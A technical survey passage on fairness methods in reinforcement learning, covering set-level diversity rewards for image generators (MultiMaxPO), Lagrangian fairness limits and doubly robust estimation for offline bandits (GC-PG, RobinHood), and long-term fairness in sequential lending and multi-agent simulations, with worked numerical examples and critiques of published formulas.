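Fair-GRPO's reward for a picture depends on the other pictures in the group. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) proves that some such dependence is necessary for its objective to reward balance, and introduces another way to create it, called MultiMaxPO. The program scores every picture on every category, keeps the best score in the set for each category and adds up these best scores:

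G = Σ_d max_i r_d(x_i)

where r_d(x_i) is the score of picture x_i for category d. This is a set-level reward. A second good example of a category adds little to G, while the first example of a missing category adds a lot.

Suppose each picture belongs to exactly one category, and the generator produces category d with probability q_d. A set of k independent pictures includes at least one from category d with probability 1 − (1 − q_d)^k, so

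E[G] = Σ_d [1 − (1 − q_d)^k]

For k = 1, the expected reward is Σ q_d, which is always 1. A generator that produces only men gets the same expected reward as a balanced one, so the gradient is zero. For k = 2, a generator that produces 80% men and 20% women gets 0.96 + 0.36 = 1.32, while a balanced one gets 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The gain from making category d more likely is k(1 − q_d)^(k−1), which is larger for rarer categories. These gains must be equal at the optimum, so for any k above 1 the probabilities must be equal.

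Fixed but unequal rewards for the categories would not solve the problem. If every picture of a woman received a reward of 1 and every picture of a man received 0, the expected reward would be the share of women, and training would push that share toward 100%. In a simulation with nine categories, rewarding one category did concentrate the policy on it, while MultiMaxPO spread the policy over all nine. Count rewards avoid this concentration because the reward for a category falls as the category becomes more common.

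To divide G among the pictures, MultiMaxPO asks how much the best score in each category would fall without a given picture. That picture's credit is the sum of these losses. Suppose a classifier scores three pictures as follows:

| Picture | Score for "man" | Score for "woman" | Total when scored alone | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
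| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing picture 3 would lower the best score for "woman" from 0.7 to 0.2, so picture 3 gets a reward of 0.5. Removing picture 1 would cause a loss of only 0.1, because picture 2 would replace it. The amount subtracted from the set's reward acts as a baseline, as it does for the contributions of single loan decisions.

In the main experiments, the program generated 16 pictures per prompt and averaged such comparisons over smaller subsets of those pictures. It then subtracted another baseline, so a picture that only repeats a well-covered category can get a negative advantage. It also rescaled the advantages separately for each category before adding them up.

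### The comparison on perceived race

The MultiMaxPO paper compares its method with single-picture scores and with a version of Fair-GRPO's count reward. All three methods trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same 1,080 neutral prompts, with the same number of pictures and the same classifier, CLIP, and differed only in how they assigned credit. The test used 200 prompts that name occupations, with 16 pictures each, and five categories of perceived race: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. FairFace, a classifier not used in training, also labelled the test pictures.

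The fairness score for D categories with shares p_d is

F = 1 − Σ_d |p_d − 1/D| / [2(1 − 1/D)]

It is 1 when all shares are equal and 0 when one category has everything.

| Reward | F under CLIP (used in training) | F under FairFace (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.423 | 0.494 |
| Each picture scored alone | 0.450 | 0.521 |
| Counts | 0.479 | 0.561 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.771 |

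Single-picture scores produced a small gain despite the proof because the program rescaled each category's scores separately before adding them, so the total was no longer the same for every picture. With only two categories, the rescaled scores still cancel exactly. When the developers trained on gender alone, single-picture scoring therefore gave every picture an advantage of zero and did not change the model.

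MultiMaxPO reduced the share of people whom FairFace labelled White from 57% to 27%. The share labelled Black rose from 3% to 8%, still far below the 20% that an even split across five categories would give. The balance came largely from combining results across different prompts. All five categories appeared in only 19% of the 16-picture sets, compared with 9% for the original model and 86% for a generator that picked each category with equal probability.

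It is not fully clear why count rewards did so much worse. They use only each picture's most likely label, so a picture that CLIP scores as 45% Latino and 55% White counts only as White. They also give no credit for a category unless at least one picture in the group is labeled with it. However, two versions that used the full scores achieved 0.576 and 0.557 under FairFace, no better than the 0.578 from a single run with hard counts. The comparison also tests only Fair-GRPO's reward formula, without the larger prompt collection and purpose-built classifiers that Chen and colleagues used.

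The size of the set had a large effect. The developers trained five models on race that differed only in k, the number of pictures in a set:

| k | F under CLIP (used in training) | F under FairFace (independent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.773 |
| 7 | 0.683 | 0.759 |
| 13 | 0.703 | 0.759 |

In theory, every set size k above 1 has the same optimum, but larger sets give rare categories more chances to contribute to the reward. Fairness kept improving up to k = 13 when measured by CLIP, but levelled off at k = 5 when measured by FairFace or by a third classifier not used in training, so the gains beyond k = 5 seem specific to CLIP. The developers therefore set k to the number of categories, the smallest size that allows a set to include them all, rather than the value with the highest training score.

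The advantage over count rewards also shrank when the test prompts used phrases such as "a portrait of a nurse" instead of the standard template. Under FairFace, it fell from 0.21 to between 0.06 and 0.08.

Gender was harder to improve. The original model was already close to balanced, with a score of 0.823 under FairFace. MultiMaxPO lowered this to 0.808, and count rewards to 0.600. Part of the reason may be that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so small random imbalances cause large updates. For example, a chance split of six men to four women gives count rewards of only −0.41 and +0.41, but the division turns them into advantages of −0.82 and +1.22.

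A reward for balance also depends on training prompts that are skewed in the same direction as the prompts people will use later. A second generator, FLUX.1-dev, produced 91% women on a sample of the neutral training prompts but 65% men on the occupation prompts. Rewards for balance on the training prompts therefore pushed it towards men. The share of men on the occupation prompts rose to 71% with count rewards and stayed at 65% with MultiMaxPO. When the developers trained on other occupation prompts instead, MultiMaxPO raised the fairness score from 0.705 to 0.795.

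MultiMaxPO can reward only images that the generator produces during training, so it cannot reward a category that never appears among them.

### Texts scored one at a time

Scoring outputs separately works when a single output can be unfair on its own. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) uses GRPO to reduce prejudiced language in text. A small model scores each text for how free of bias it is, and GRPO compares four texts written for the same prompt. If their rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The least biased text therefore becomes more likely, even when all four are biased.

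The other texts serve only as a baseline, so the reward does not measure balance across texts. If a model wrote a hundred inoffensive stories about doctors and made every doctor a man, each story could still earn a high reward. Correcting this would require a reward based on counts or on the whole set of stories, as with images.

Reddy and colleagues trained Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and compared GRPO with PPO and with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse texts. On BOLD, a test that measures toxic language in free writing, average toxicity fell from 0.0293 to 0.0140 with GRPO, 0.0222 with DPO and 0.0268 with PPO. On BBQ, which asks questions that the given information cannot answer, the model correctly declined to guess 31.2% of the time, up from 27.5%. Its score on a test of common misconceptions also rose slightly.

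PPO's weak results may be due to its critic, which barely improved at predicting rewards during training. GRPO's BBQ score improved with group size, from 27.8% with two texts per prompt to 31.2% with four and 37.8% with eight. A larger group only provides a better comparison for the same reward, whereas a larger k in MultiMaxPO changes what the program rewards. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, GRPO again did best on the other tests, but all three methods made the BBQ score worse.

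## How can a limit on unfairness be enforced when learning from past decisions?

Most of the rewards for loans, rankings and images use a fairness weight λ that the designer fixes before training. A regulator or a hospital is more likely to set a limit, such as a gap of at most 0.1 between two groups, but a limit does not translate directly into a value of λ. Enforcing a limit is even harder when the only data are records of past decisions, because they contain outcomes only for the decisions taken, not for the alternatives.

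### Why a fixed weight does not control the gap

Suppose the bank wants an expected demographic parity gap of at most 0.1 among its ten applicants. It maximises the expected share of correct decisions minus λ times the gap. Approving the group B applicant who scores 0.4 narrows the gap with the least loss of accuracy. This lowers expected accuracy by 0.02 and the gap by 0.2, so it raises the objective only if λ is above 0.1. For any smaller λ the gap stays at 0.2, and for any larger λ it is zero. The best policy within the limit approves this applicant half the time. At λ = 0.1 that policy ties with many others, and at any other λ it is not optimal.

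Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no weight lets the correct answer even tie for the minimum. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit such as 0.5. If sin x is added to the objective with a weight below 1, the minimum is at sin x = 1, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, the minimum is at sin x = 0, which is far below the limit and makes cos x larger than it needs to be. With a weight of exactly 1, the two ends tie, and the correct answer between them is still not a minimum.

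Finding a tolerable penalty weight also takes a lot of computation, because each attempt is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues describe a case in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable weight took seven runs. They also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable, because relaxing it visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

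### A weight that adjusts itself

A Lagrange multiplier is a fairness weight that the program updates during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(gap − ε))

Here ε is the limit and β sets the size of the step. The weight rises while the gap exceeds the limit and falls afterwards, but never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". The update uses only the value of the gap, so it works for measures that have no useful derivative. (The proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues relies on this too, while training the model itself on a smooth penalty.)

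The multiplier λ can overshoot. Suppose the bank starts at λ = 0 with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.15, and finds the best policy for each λ. The gap is 0.2, so λ rises by 0.015 per round. After seven rounds it reaches 0.105 and the gap drops to zero. Then λ falls to 0.09, the gap returns to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle the gap averages 0.1, but neither policy has that gap. The bank could choose between the two policies at random for each applicant, much as Agarwal et al. combine their classifiers.

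Other remedies damp the cycle. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a controller from control engineering that, like a thermostat, holds a quantity at a set level. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated violation, while the PID version also responds to the violation's current size and how fast it is changing. Ramirez and colleagues needed this kind of controller, with enough damping, to solve the cosine problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second penalty that acts at once and grows if the violation persists. None of these methods ensures that a limit met on the training data will hold for new people.

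### Estimating a policy that nobody has used

The logging policy is the rule that produced the past decisions. A program that trains a new policy from records of those decisions has to estimate rewards and gaps for decisions that the logging policy often did not take.

Suppose a pharmacy reminds patients to collect their medicine. It has sent each reminder either immediately, with probability 0.8, or a day later, with probability 0.2. It wants to know what the collection rate would be if it always waited a day. Of the ten patients in its records, three got the later reminder, and two of those three collected their medicine.

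One option is to fit a reward model r̂, which predicts the outcome of each decision for each patient. If it predicts 0.6 for a later reminder, the estimate is 0.6, and any error in the model becomes an error in the estimate. Importance weighting needs no such model. It divides each matching outcome by the probability of the decision that led to it, so every patient with a later reminder counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. Two of the three patients with a later reminder collected their medicine, so the estimate is (5 + 5)/10 = 1.0. If all three had collected it, the estimate would have been 1.5, which is impossible for a rate.

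The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weighting only to correct the model's errors:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_log(aᵢ | xᵢ)) (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

where r̂(xᵢ, π) is the predicted average reward under the new policy π, and π_log is the logging policy. For the pharmacy, this gives 0.6 + (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6)/10 = 0.7.

In the table, the true rate is assumed to be 0.7 for every patient, and the model always predicts 0.6. The fourth column shows the result if the pharmacy wrongly believes it sent later reminders with probability 0.25.

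| Method | Ten records | Average estimate | Average with the wrong probability | Variance per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Importance weighting | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 3.01 |
| Doubly robust | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.09 |

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, introduced the estimator to policy learning and proved that its bias is the average product of the reward model's error and the relative error in the probabilities. If either error is zero, so is the bias. Here the errors are −0.1 and 0.2, so the bias is −0.02. Dudík et al. tested the three methods on nine classification datasets, revealing the loss for only one randomly chosen label per example. The reward model alone was badly biased, while the other two methods were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates had the lower variance of the two.

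No estimator can make up for decisions the logging policy never took. If the bank has only ever approved people who score above 0.5, its records contain no repayments by anyone below that score, and the importance weight for approving such a person would require dividing by zero. The bank then has to rely on the reward model, which extrapolates from people who scored higher.

### GC-PG: a limit on the difference in reward

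Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, combine a multiplier with doubly robust estimates in a method called GC-PG. It maximises the average reward V subject to

|V_A − V_B| ≤ ε

where V_A and V_B are the average rewards of the two groups. For reminders, this limits the difference in collection rates.

The limit turns into a weight on each person's reward. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population, and suppose group A is ahead. The program maximises

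p_A V_A + p_B V_B − λ(V_A − V_B − ε) = (p_A − λ)V_A + (p_B + λ)V_B + λε

A random batch already contains the groups in proportions p_A and p_B, so we divide by these shares to get the weight per person:

- 1 − λ/p_A for someone in group A
- 1 + λ/p_B for someone in group B

A second multiplier, η, handles the case where B is ahead, so λ − η replaces λ in both weights. As with the linearised rewards for loan approvals, this lowers the weight for the group that is ahead and raises it for the other.

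Guo and colleagues print the weights as 1 − λ + η and 1 + λ − η, leaving out the groups' shares of the population. If the groups are equally large, this only halves the effect of λ. If A makes up 80% of the population and λ = 0.1, the correct weights are 0.875 and 1.5, but the printed ones are 0.9 and 1.1. With the printed weights, the penalty applies to 0.8V_A − 0.2V_B, which rises when both groups improve equally, even though the gap between them stays the same.

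The paper is also inconsistent about which group λ penalises. In the objective, λ penalises a lead by group 0, but in the gradient it lowers the weight of group 1. The update rule for λ agrees with the gradient, so a program that uses those two formulas still moves the gap in the right direction.

Before training the policy, the program fits a reward model to the records, using boosted decision trees. In each round, it draws decisions from the current policy for the recorded people, predicts their rewards with the model, multiplies them by the group weights and takes a score-function step. It then makes a doubly robust estimate of each group's average reward and updates the multipliers:

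λ ← λ + β(V̂_A − V̂_B − ε)
η ← η + β(V̂_B − V̂_A − ε)

Since the model can predict a reward for every possible decision, the program could sum over the decisions instead of sampling them. Guo and colleagues prove that the gradient of the average reward shrinks during training, up to an error that depends on the estimates. They do not prove that the final gap is within the limit.

### What a negative weight means

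If λ rises above p_A, the weight on group A's rewards becomes negative, so the program's objective increases as outcomes in that group get worse. In the pharmacy, the program would search for reminder times that make patients in A less likely to collect their medicine.

This can happen even with a modest limit. GC-PG's policy takes each person's group as an input, so a sufficiently flexible policy can choose reminder times separately for A and B. Halving every reward in A does not change which reminder time is best for A. Positive weights can therefore narrow the gap only where there is a trade-off between the groups, for example because they share the parameters of a small network. Suppose there is no trade-off, the best times give collection rates of 0.80 in A and 0.70 in B, and the limit is 0.05. The policy can then comply only by lowering A's rate to 0.75, which benefits nobody in B.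 The multiplier rises until A's weight reaches zero. The weight then stays close to zero but keeps changing sign, so the program alternates between helping A and harming it.

Guo and colleagues recognise that a negative weight means "explicitly harming one group's performance" and cap both multipliers at 0.5, which keeps the weights printed in their paper between 0.5 and 1.5. To keep the weights that include group shares from becoming negative, the cap would have to be below the share of the group that is ahead. But once a multiplier reaches the cap, the weight is fixed again, and the gap can stay above the limit indefinitely.

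### Results for GC-PG

Guo and colleagues converted three classification datasets into logged decisions. The datasets were a drug-use survey of 1,876 people, the grades of 2,392 students, and Adult. They used three logging policies, one that chose at random, one that took the same decision 90% of the time, and a mediocre learned policy. Each record kept one decision and a reward of 1 if the decision matched the true label. The limit therefore applied to the difference in accuracy between groups, so a policy could meet it and still have a large demographic parity gap.

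Training without a limit widened the gaps. On Adult with random logging, the difference in accuracy between men and women grew from 0.003 to 0.165. The table gives averages over 30 runs with random logging.

| Data and groups | Limit | Reward, no limit | Gap, no limit | Reward, GC-PG | Gap, GC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, education | 0.03 | 0.526 | 0.086 | 0.521 | 0.033 |
| Drug use, gender | 0.03 | 0.470 | 0.081 | 0.489 | 0.046 |
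| Adult, gender | 0.07 | 0.792 | 0.165 | 0.801 | 0.061 |
| Adult, race | 0.05 | 0.805 | 0.084 | 0.798 | 0.058 |
| Grades, parents' education | 0.07 | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.612 | 0.049 |

The gaps shrank considerably with little loss of reward. In a few cases the reward rose, but by less than the variation between runs. Tighter limits could lower the reward more. For example, when the records came from the policy that mostly repeated one decision, a limit of 0.05 for gender on Adult lowered the reward from 0.787 to 0.709.

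However, the method does not reliably enforce its limit. Across the five rows and three logging policies, the average gap exceeded the limit in six of fifteen cases, including all three for race on Adult, where the excess was at most 0.008. The drug dataset is too small to show whether the limit holds. Its test set had about 563 people, and if they were split evenly between two groups, a policy with no true gap and an accuracy of 0.5 would show an average gap of about 0.03 by chance.

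With more than two groups, GC-PG at each step applies the limit only to the two groups that are furthest apart. For three levels of education in the drug data, a limit of 0.05 reduced the largest gap from 0.102 to 0.048 with random logging, while the reward fell from 0.515 to 0.484.

The most realistic test used 320,120 records of prescription reminders, with twelve possible sending times.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
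|---|---|---|---|
| Past reminders | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Trained with no limit | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| GC-PG | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

GC-PG raised the estimated collection rate by 0.06 for both women and men, so the gap between them did not change. Compared with training without a limit, the rate was 0.02 higher for men and 0.01 lower for women, so the limit helped men as well as holding women back. These are estimates from old records, and Guo and colleagues do not report a trial with real patients. They also treat the past sending times as random, because messages went out as soon as the medicine was ready. If medicines for certain illnesses tend to be ready at certain hours, an effect of the illness could appear in the estimates as an effect of the hour.

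### RobinHood: a test before release

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, an algorithm that also learns from logged decisions but may return no policy.

Users define unfairness as a quantity g that is zero or negative when a policy is acceptable. For a limit ε on the demographic parity gap, g is the gap minus ε. Users can build their own measures by adding, multiplying or dividing the groups' rates, or by taking absolute values and maxima. They also choose δ, the acceptable probability of getting an unfair policy.

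The program uses 40% of the training data to find a candidate policy and the other 60% to test it. It finds the candidate by black-box search, which tries many settings of the policy's parameters and compares their scores without computing gradients. A setting's score is its importance-weighted reward if the program predicts that it will pass the test. Otherwise, the score is lower than any possible reward, and it falls further as the predicted violation grows. This steers the search first towards policies that are predicted to pass, and then towards those with higher rewards. The program also doubles the margin of error during the search, because a candidate chosen for looking fair on one part of the data will tend to look less fair on the other.

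The safety test then computes an upper bound on g from the held-out data. Suppose the candidate approves 60% of men and 55% of women in that data, the limit is 0.10 and δ is 5%. With 500 people in each group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives each rate a margin of about 0.066. The true gap could then be as large as 0.05 + 2 × 0.066 = 0.18, so the program returns "No Solution Found". With 5,000 people in each group, the upper bound on the gap is 0.092 and the candidate passes. Measures that depend on outcomes need more data, because RobinHood estimates them with importance weights. Weights of up to 5 make the margin five times as wide, so getting the same margin requires data on 25 times as many people.

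Metevier and colleagues prove that RobinHood returns an unfair policy with probability at most δ. An ordinary confidence bound is enough because the test data are not used to choose the candidate. They also prove that, given enough data, the program will return a solution if one exists that meets the fairness limit by some margin. The first guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as a success, so if δ is 5% and the program returns a policy in only 10% of runs, up to half of those policies could be unfair. This guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the records, and it becomes approximate if the user replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which requires less data.

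### Tutoring, loans and recidivism

For the tutoring experiment, Metevier and colleagues recruited people to learn an invented arithmetic operation from an online tutorial and then answer ten questions. One of the three tutorials gave men a clear definition and women a false one. The researchers collected data from 1,403 women and 1,178 men, then reweighted it to imitate a population that was 80% male. In that population, a program that maximises the average score can do well by choosing the tutorial that misleads women.

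The loan experiment used the German credit records and limited the demographic parity gap to 0.23. As the training data grew from 90 to 400 examples, RobinHood's reward approached that of its competitors. But the competitors, including a version of RobinHood without the safety test, soon produced fair policies as well. Because the limit was so loose, the experiment does not show what RobinHood does when fairness and reward conflict. In a second loan experiment, with simulated rewards and a different fairness measure, 5% of RobinHood's policies were unfair.

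The third experiment used ProPublica's recidivism data and constrained how often the policy made the same decision for defendants of different races. Metevier and colleagues concluded that RobinHood's fair policies performed competitively in all three applications. One reviewer for the conference that accepted the paper noted that the other algorithms' failure rates approached RobinHood's as the training data grew (NeurIPS, 2019).

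### Is the guarantee worth its price?

Guo and colleagues object that RobinHood's guarantee makes it too conservative and that black-box search does not scale. Their strongest evidence for the first objection comes from the drug data. With a limit of 0.03, RobinHood's average reward was between 0.12 and 0.20, while choosing among the four decisions at random would have earned about 0.25 with almost no gap. With a limit of 0.05, RobinHood's reward rose to between 0.45 and 0.52. For gender, it earned more than GC-PG at this higher limit under all three logging policies, although its gap was larger under two of them.

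This comparison may not have tested the complete RobinHood algorithm. Guo and colleagues describe its search for a candidate but mention neither the held-out data nor the option of returning no solution. They also do not report δ or how often RobinHood returned no solution. On Adult, with records from the learned logging policy and a limit of 0.07 on the gender gap, RobinHood's average gap was 0.095, with a standard deviation of only 0.011 between runs. A working safety test should have rejected most of these policies.

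One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why RobinHood did not return a uniformly random policy instead of nothing. A random policy would satisfy a limit based on demographic parity, but not always one based on outcomes. In the tutoring experiment, a random policy would still show a third of the women the false definition. In the pharmacy data, where Guo and colleagues treat the sending times as random, women collected their medicine more often than men.

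The objection about scale holds for the original search method, which tracks how every pair of parameters varies together. A network of the size Guo and colleagues used has about 473,000 parameters on the reminder data, or more than 10¹¹ pairs.

But the guarantee comes from the safety test, which works however the candidate was found. The Seldonian Toolkit, later software for algorithms of this kind, includes a loan example that finds its candidate by gradient descent. The software also accepts deep neural networks, according to Hoag, Kostas and colleagues in *Seldonian Toolkit*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same two steps, finding a candidate and then testing it, to language models. A developer could likewise train a policy with GC-PG and release it only if it passes a test on held-out records.

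The need for data would remain. In Hoag and colleagues' example with simulated house prices, the software returned no model until it had about 1,000 records. The NeurIPS reviewer who suggested the random policy also proposed a simpler method to compare with RobinHood, which combined a Lagrange multiplier with importance-weighted estimates, and expected it to do "pretty well". GC-PG is close to that method and, like it, offers no guarantee for any particular policy it returns.

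## What changes when today's decisions affect later outcomes?

Contextual bandits and RobinHood's guarantee both assume that today's decisions do not change future applicants. Lending breaks this assumption because repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so this year's loans change who qualifies next year.

### How equal approval rates can widen a gap

Suppose the ten applicants' scores are their true chances of repaying. Repaying a loan raises a person's score by 0.1, and defaulting lowers it by 0.2. A borrower with score p can then expect a change of

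0.1p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.3p − 0.2

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank makes three loans in group A and two in group B. To equalise the approval rates, it also approves the group B applicant at 0.4.

| Mean score | Before | After, same threshold for all | After, equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| Group B | 0.440 | 0.444 | 0.428 |
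| Gap | 0.160 | 0.180 | 0.196 |

Equal approval rates leave group B worse off than before, because the extra borrower loses 0.08 on average. By the second round, there is a 60% chance that this borrower has defaulted and now scores 0.2. If group A again gets three loans, equal rates then require a loan to the group B applicant who scores 0.3, and that applicant loses 0.11 on average.

The result depends on who gets the extra loans. If the bank were refusing people with a 75% chance of repaying, lending to them would raise their group's mean score. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) introduced a one-step model of this kind, in which a borrower's expected change in score is a function of their current score. It showed that common fairness criteria can harm the group they are meant to protect, and its experiments on 2003 credit scores agreed with the theory. Equal opportunity does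 not solve the problem either, because a policy can approve creditworthy applicants at equal rates while the two groups' wealth diverges sharply (*Simulating Eutopia*, 2026).

A bandit program misses these costs because it looks only at the reward for the current decision. In a Markov decision process, the program maximises the return, which is the total reward over a sequence of T steps. The score-function gradient becomes

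∇J = E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) × (r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T)]

where s_t is the state at step t. As with places in a ranking, each decision gets credit only for the rewards from its own step onwards. If a default leads to refusals in later rounds, the lost rewards now count against the loan that failed.

### Why a long-run gap is not a sum of rewards

The signed difference between two groups' expected returns is easy to use as a reward because it is a sum over steps, so a program can add each reward in group A and subtract each reward in group B. The absolute difference is harder to use because the absolute gaps at each step don't necessarily add up to the total absolute gap. If group A gets three more loans than group B in one month and three fewer in the next, the total gap is zero, but the monthly gaps add up to six. Whether a loan in group A widens or narrows the total gap depends on the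 rest of the sequence.

Approval rates add a second complication, because they are ratios of totals. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example with a blue group and a red group:

| | Blue: approved / applied | Red: approved / applied | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 |
| Second round | 100 / 100 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Both rounds | 100 / 101 | 1 / 101 | 0.98 |

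A reward based on the gap in each round would score this bank as perfectly fair. It would also depend on when the bank approves loans. If the bank had instead approved one of the 100 red applicants in the first round and refused the only one in the second, the red group's overall approval rate would be the same, but the gaps in the two rounds would be 0.01 and 1.

Reinforcement learning programs usually predict returns with Bellman's equation, which defines the value of a state as the expected sum of the next reward and the value of the state that follows. This works when the return is a sum of rewards, but the ratio of two sums has no such equation.

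### Changing the advantage

The numerator and denominator of an approval rate are both sums, however. Let S be a group's expected total of approvals, D its expected total of applications and z = S/D its long-run rate. By the quotient rule,

∇z = ∇S/D − S∇D/D²

and both ∇S and ∇D are ordinary policy gradients. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* penalises the squared gap between two groups, λ(z₁ − z₂)². Its fairness-aware advantage for a decision is

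A_fair = A − 2λ(z₁ − z₂)(B₁ − B₂), with B = A^S/D − S A^D/D²

where A is the usual advantage, and A^S and A^D are the decision's advantages for a group's future approvals and applications. In the example above, with λ = 1, one more approval in the red group adds about 0.019 to the objective, and one more in the blue group subtracts the same amount. The formula also covers decisions that change who applies. An additional applicant who is sure to be refused barely lowers the red group's rate, which is already near zero, but lowers the blue group's by about 0.01.

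Like the linearised rewards for single loans, these amounts are correct only near the current totals, so the program has to keep estimating S and D. In the paper's simulations, the method had the lowest bias of those tested and kept rewards high.

Other methods change the advantage more directly. A-PPO (2022) adds penalties to the advantage to enforce equal opportunity. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts long-term fairness into the advantage and handles short-term fairness separately, by altering the recorded decisions before training. Its tests simulated making bank loans, allocating attention between sites and controlling an epidemic.

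Making a policy fairer may not always require retraining. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a trained policy while it is in use. In a simulated harvesting task, the adjustment raised a welfare score that accounts for inequality. Training on that score from the start raised it more for two of the three algorithms tested.

### Fair-PPO: a penalty on past and predicted returns

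La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, add a fairness penalty to the objective of PPO, the policy-gradient method with clipped updates. Their fairness measures compare the returns of simulated agents with and without a sensitive attribute, such as an impairment that slows them down. In the version of the paper published in 2026, the penalty for demographic parity is

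α|G₁ − G₀| + β|V₁(s) − V₀(s)|

where G₁ and G₀ are the two groups' average returns in the last game, and V₁ and V₀ are their average future returns as predicted by the critic. The weights α and β set how much the past and the predicted future count.

For counterfactual fairness, the program runs a second game with each agent's sensitive attribute reversed, then compares each agent's returns in the two games. Conditional statistical parity compares only agents that share a legitimate characteristic, such as a preference for the same food. But the penalty published for it in 2025 also includes differences between agents that do not share the characteristic, so it covers every pair with different sensitive attributes and does not condition on anything.

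A more serious problem with the printed objective is that PPO follows its gradient, and the gap in past returns has zero gradient because it is fixed once the game is over. The gap in predictions has a gradient only with respect to the critic. Following it makes the critic predict equal future returns without making the policy produce them, although the policy changes as a side effect if the two share parameters. The penalty would work as intended if the program subtracted it from the rewards before computing advantages. The published code may do something like this, but the printed formula does not.

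The first test was Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents grow and eat red or blue berries. Half the agents can move only every second turn. Fair-PPO reduced the gap in rewards between fast and slow agents by up to 50–60%, but everyone collected far fewer berries:

| Remaining disparity | Weights | Reward of slow agents, compared with PPO | Reward of fast agents, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
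| 0.23 | α = 0, β = 0.25 | −53% | −56% |
| 0.26 | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | −50% | −52% |
| 0.29 | α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | −44% | −45% |
| 0.29 | α = 1, β = 1 | −47% | −47% |

La Malfa and colleagues describe these losses as comparable sacrifices by both groups. However, if both groups' rewards fall by 55%, the absolute gap between them also falls by 55%, while slow agents still earn the same fraction of what fast agents earn. Much of the improvement could therefore come from both groups earning less. For counterfactual fairness, Fair-PPO beat PPO only at high values of α and β.

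The 2026 version adds HospitalSim, a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Three learning programs assign patients to wards, send escorts to those who need help moving, and move doctors between wards. The fairness measure compares patients with and without a physical impairment.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 |
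| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 |

FEN and SOTO are earlier methods for fairness among several agents. The fairest version of Fair-PPO treated 68.69 patients a day, 35% fewer than PPO's 105.92 and 71% fewer than SOTO. It is not clear that the fairness penalty caused the drop from PPO. In the results for conditional statistical parity, La Malfa and colleagues list plain PPO at 63.85 patients a day. Plain PPO has no fairness penalty, so its performance should not depend on which fairness measure is being studied. If separate training runs of PPO can differ by 42 patients a day, the 37-patient drop may also be a difference between runs.

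### Qualification gain parity

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure fairness by how much people's qualifications improve. A gain function g(x, x′) gives the improvement when a person moves from state x to state x′. It has to be additive, so that the gains from all the steps add up to the gain from start to finish. Bellman's equation then applies to the expected total gain. A policy satisfies qualification gain parity if C, the difference between the two groups' expected total gains, is zero.

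Their objective subtracts a multiple of C², whose gradient is

∇(C²) = 2C(∇V₊ − ∇V₋)

where V₊ and V₋ are the expected total gains of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. (The paper labels this expression as the gradient of C itself.) As with the squared gap in loan approvals, the program pays for gains in the group that is behind and charges for gains in the group that is ahead, and the price shrinks as the gap closes. As in GC-PG, such a charge can encourage levelling down.

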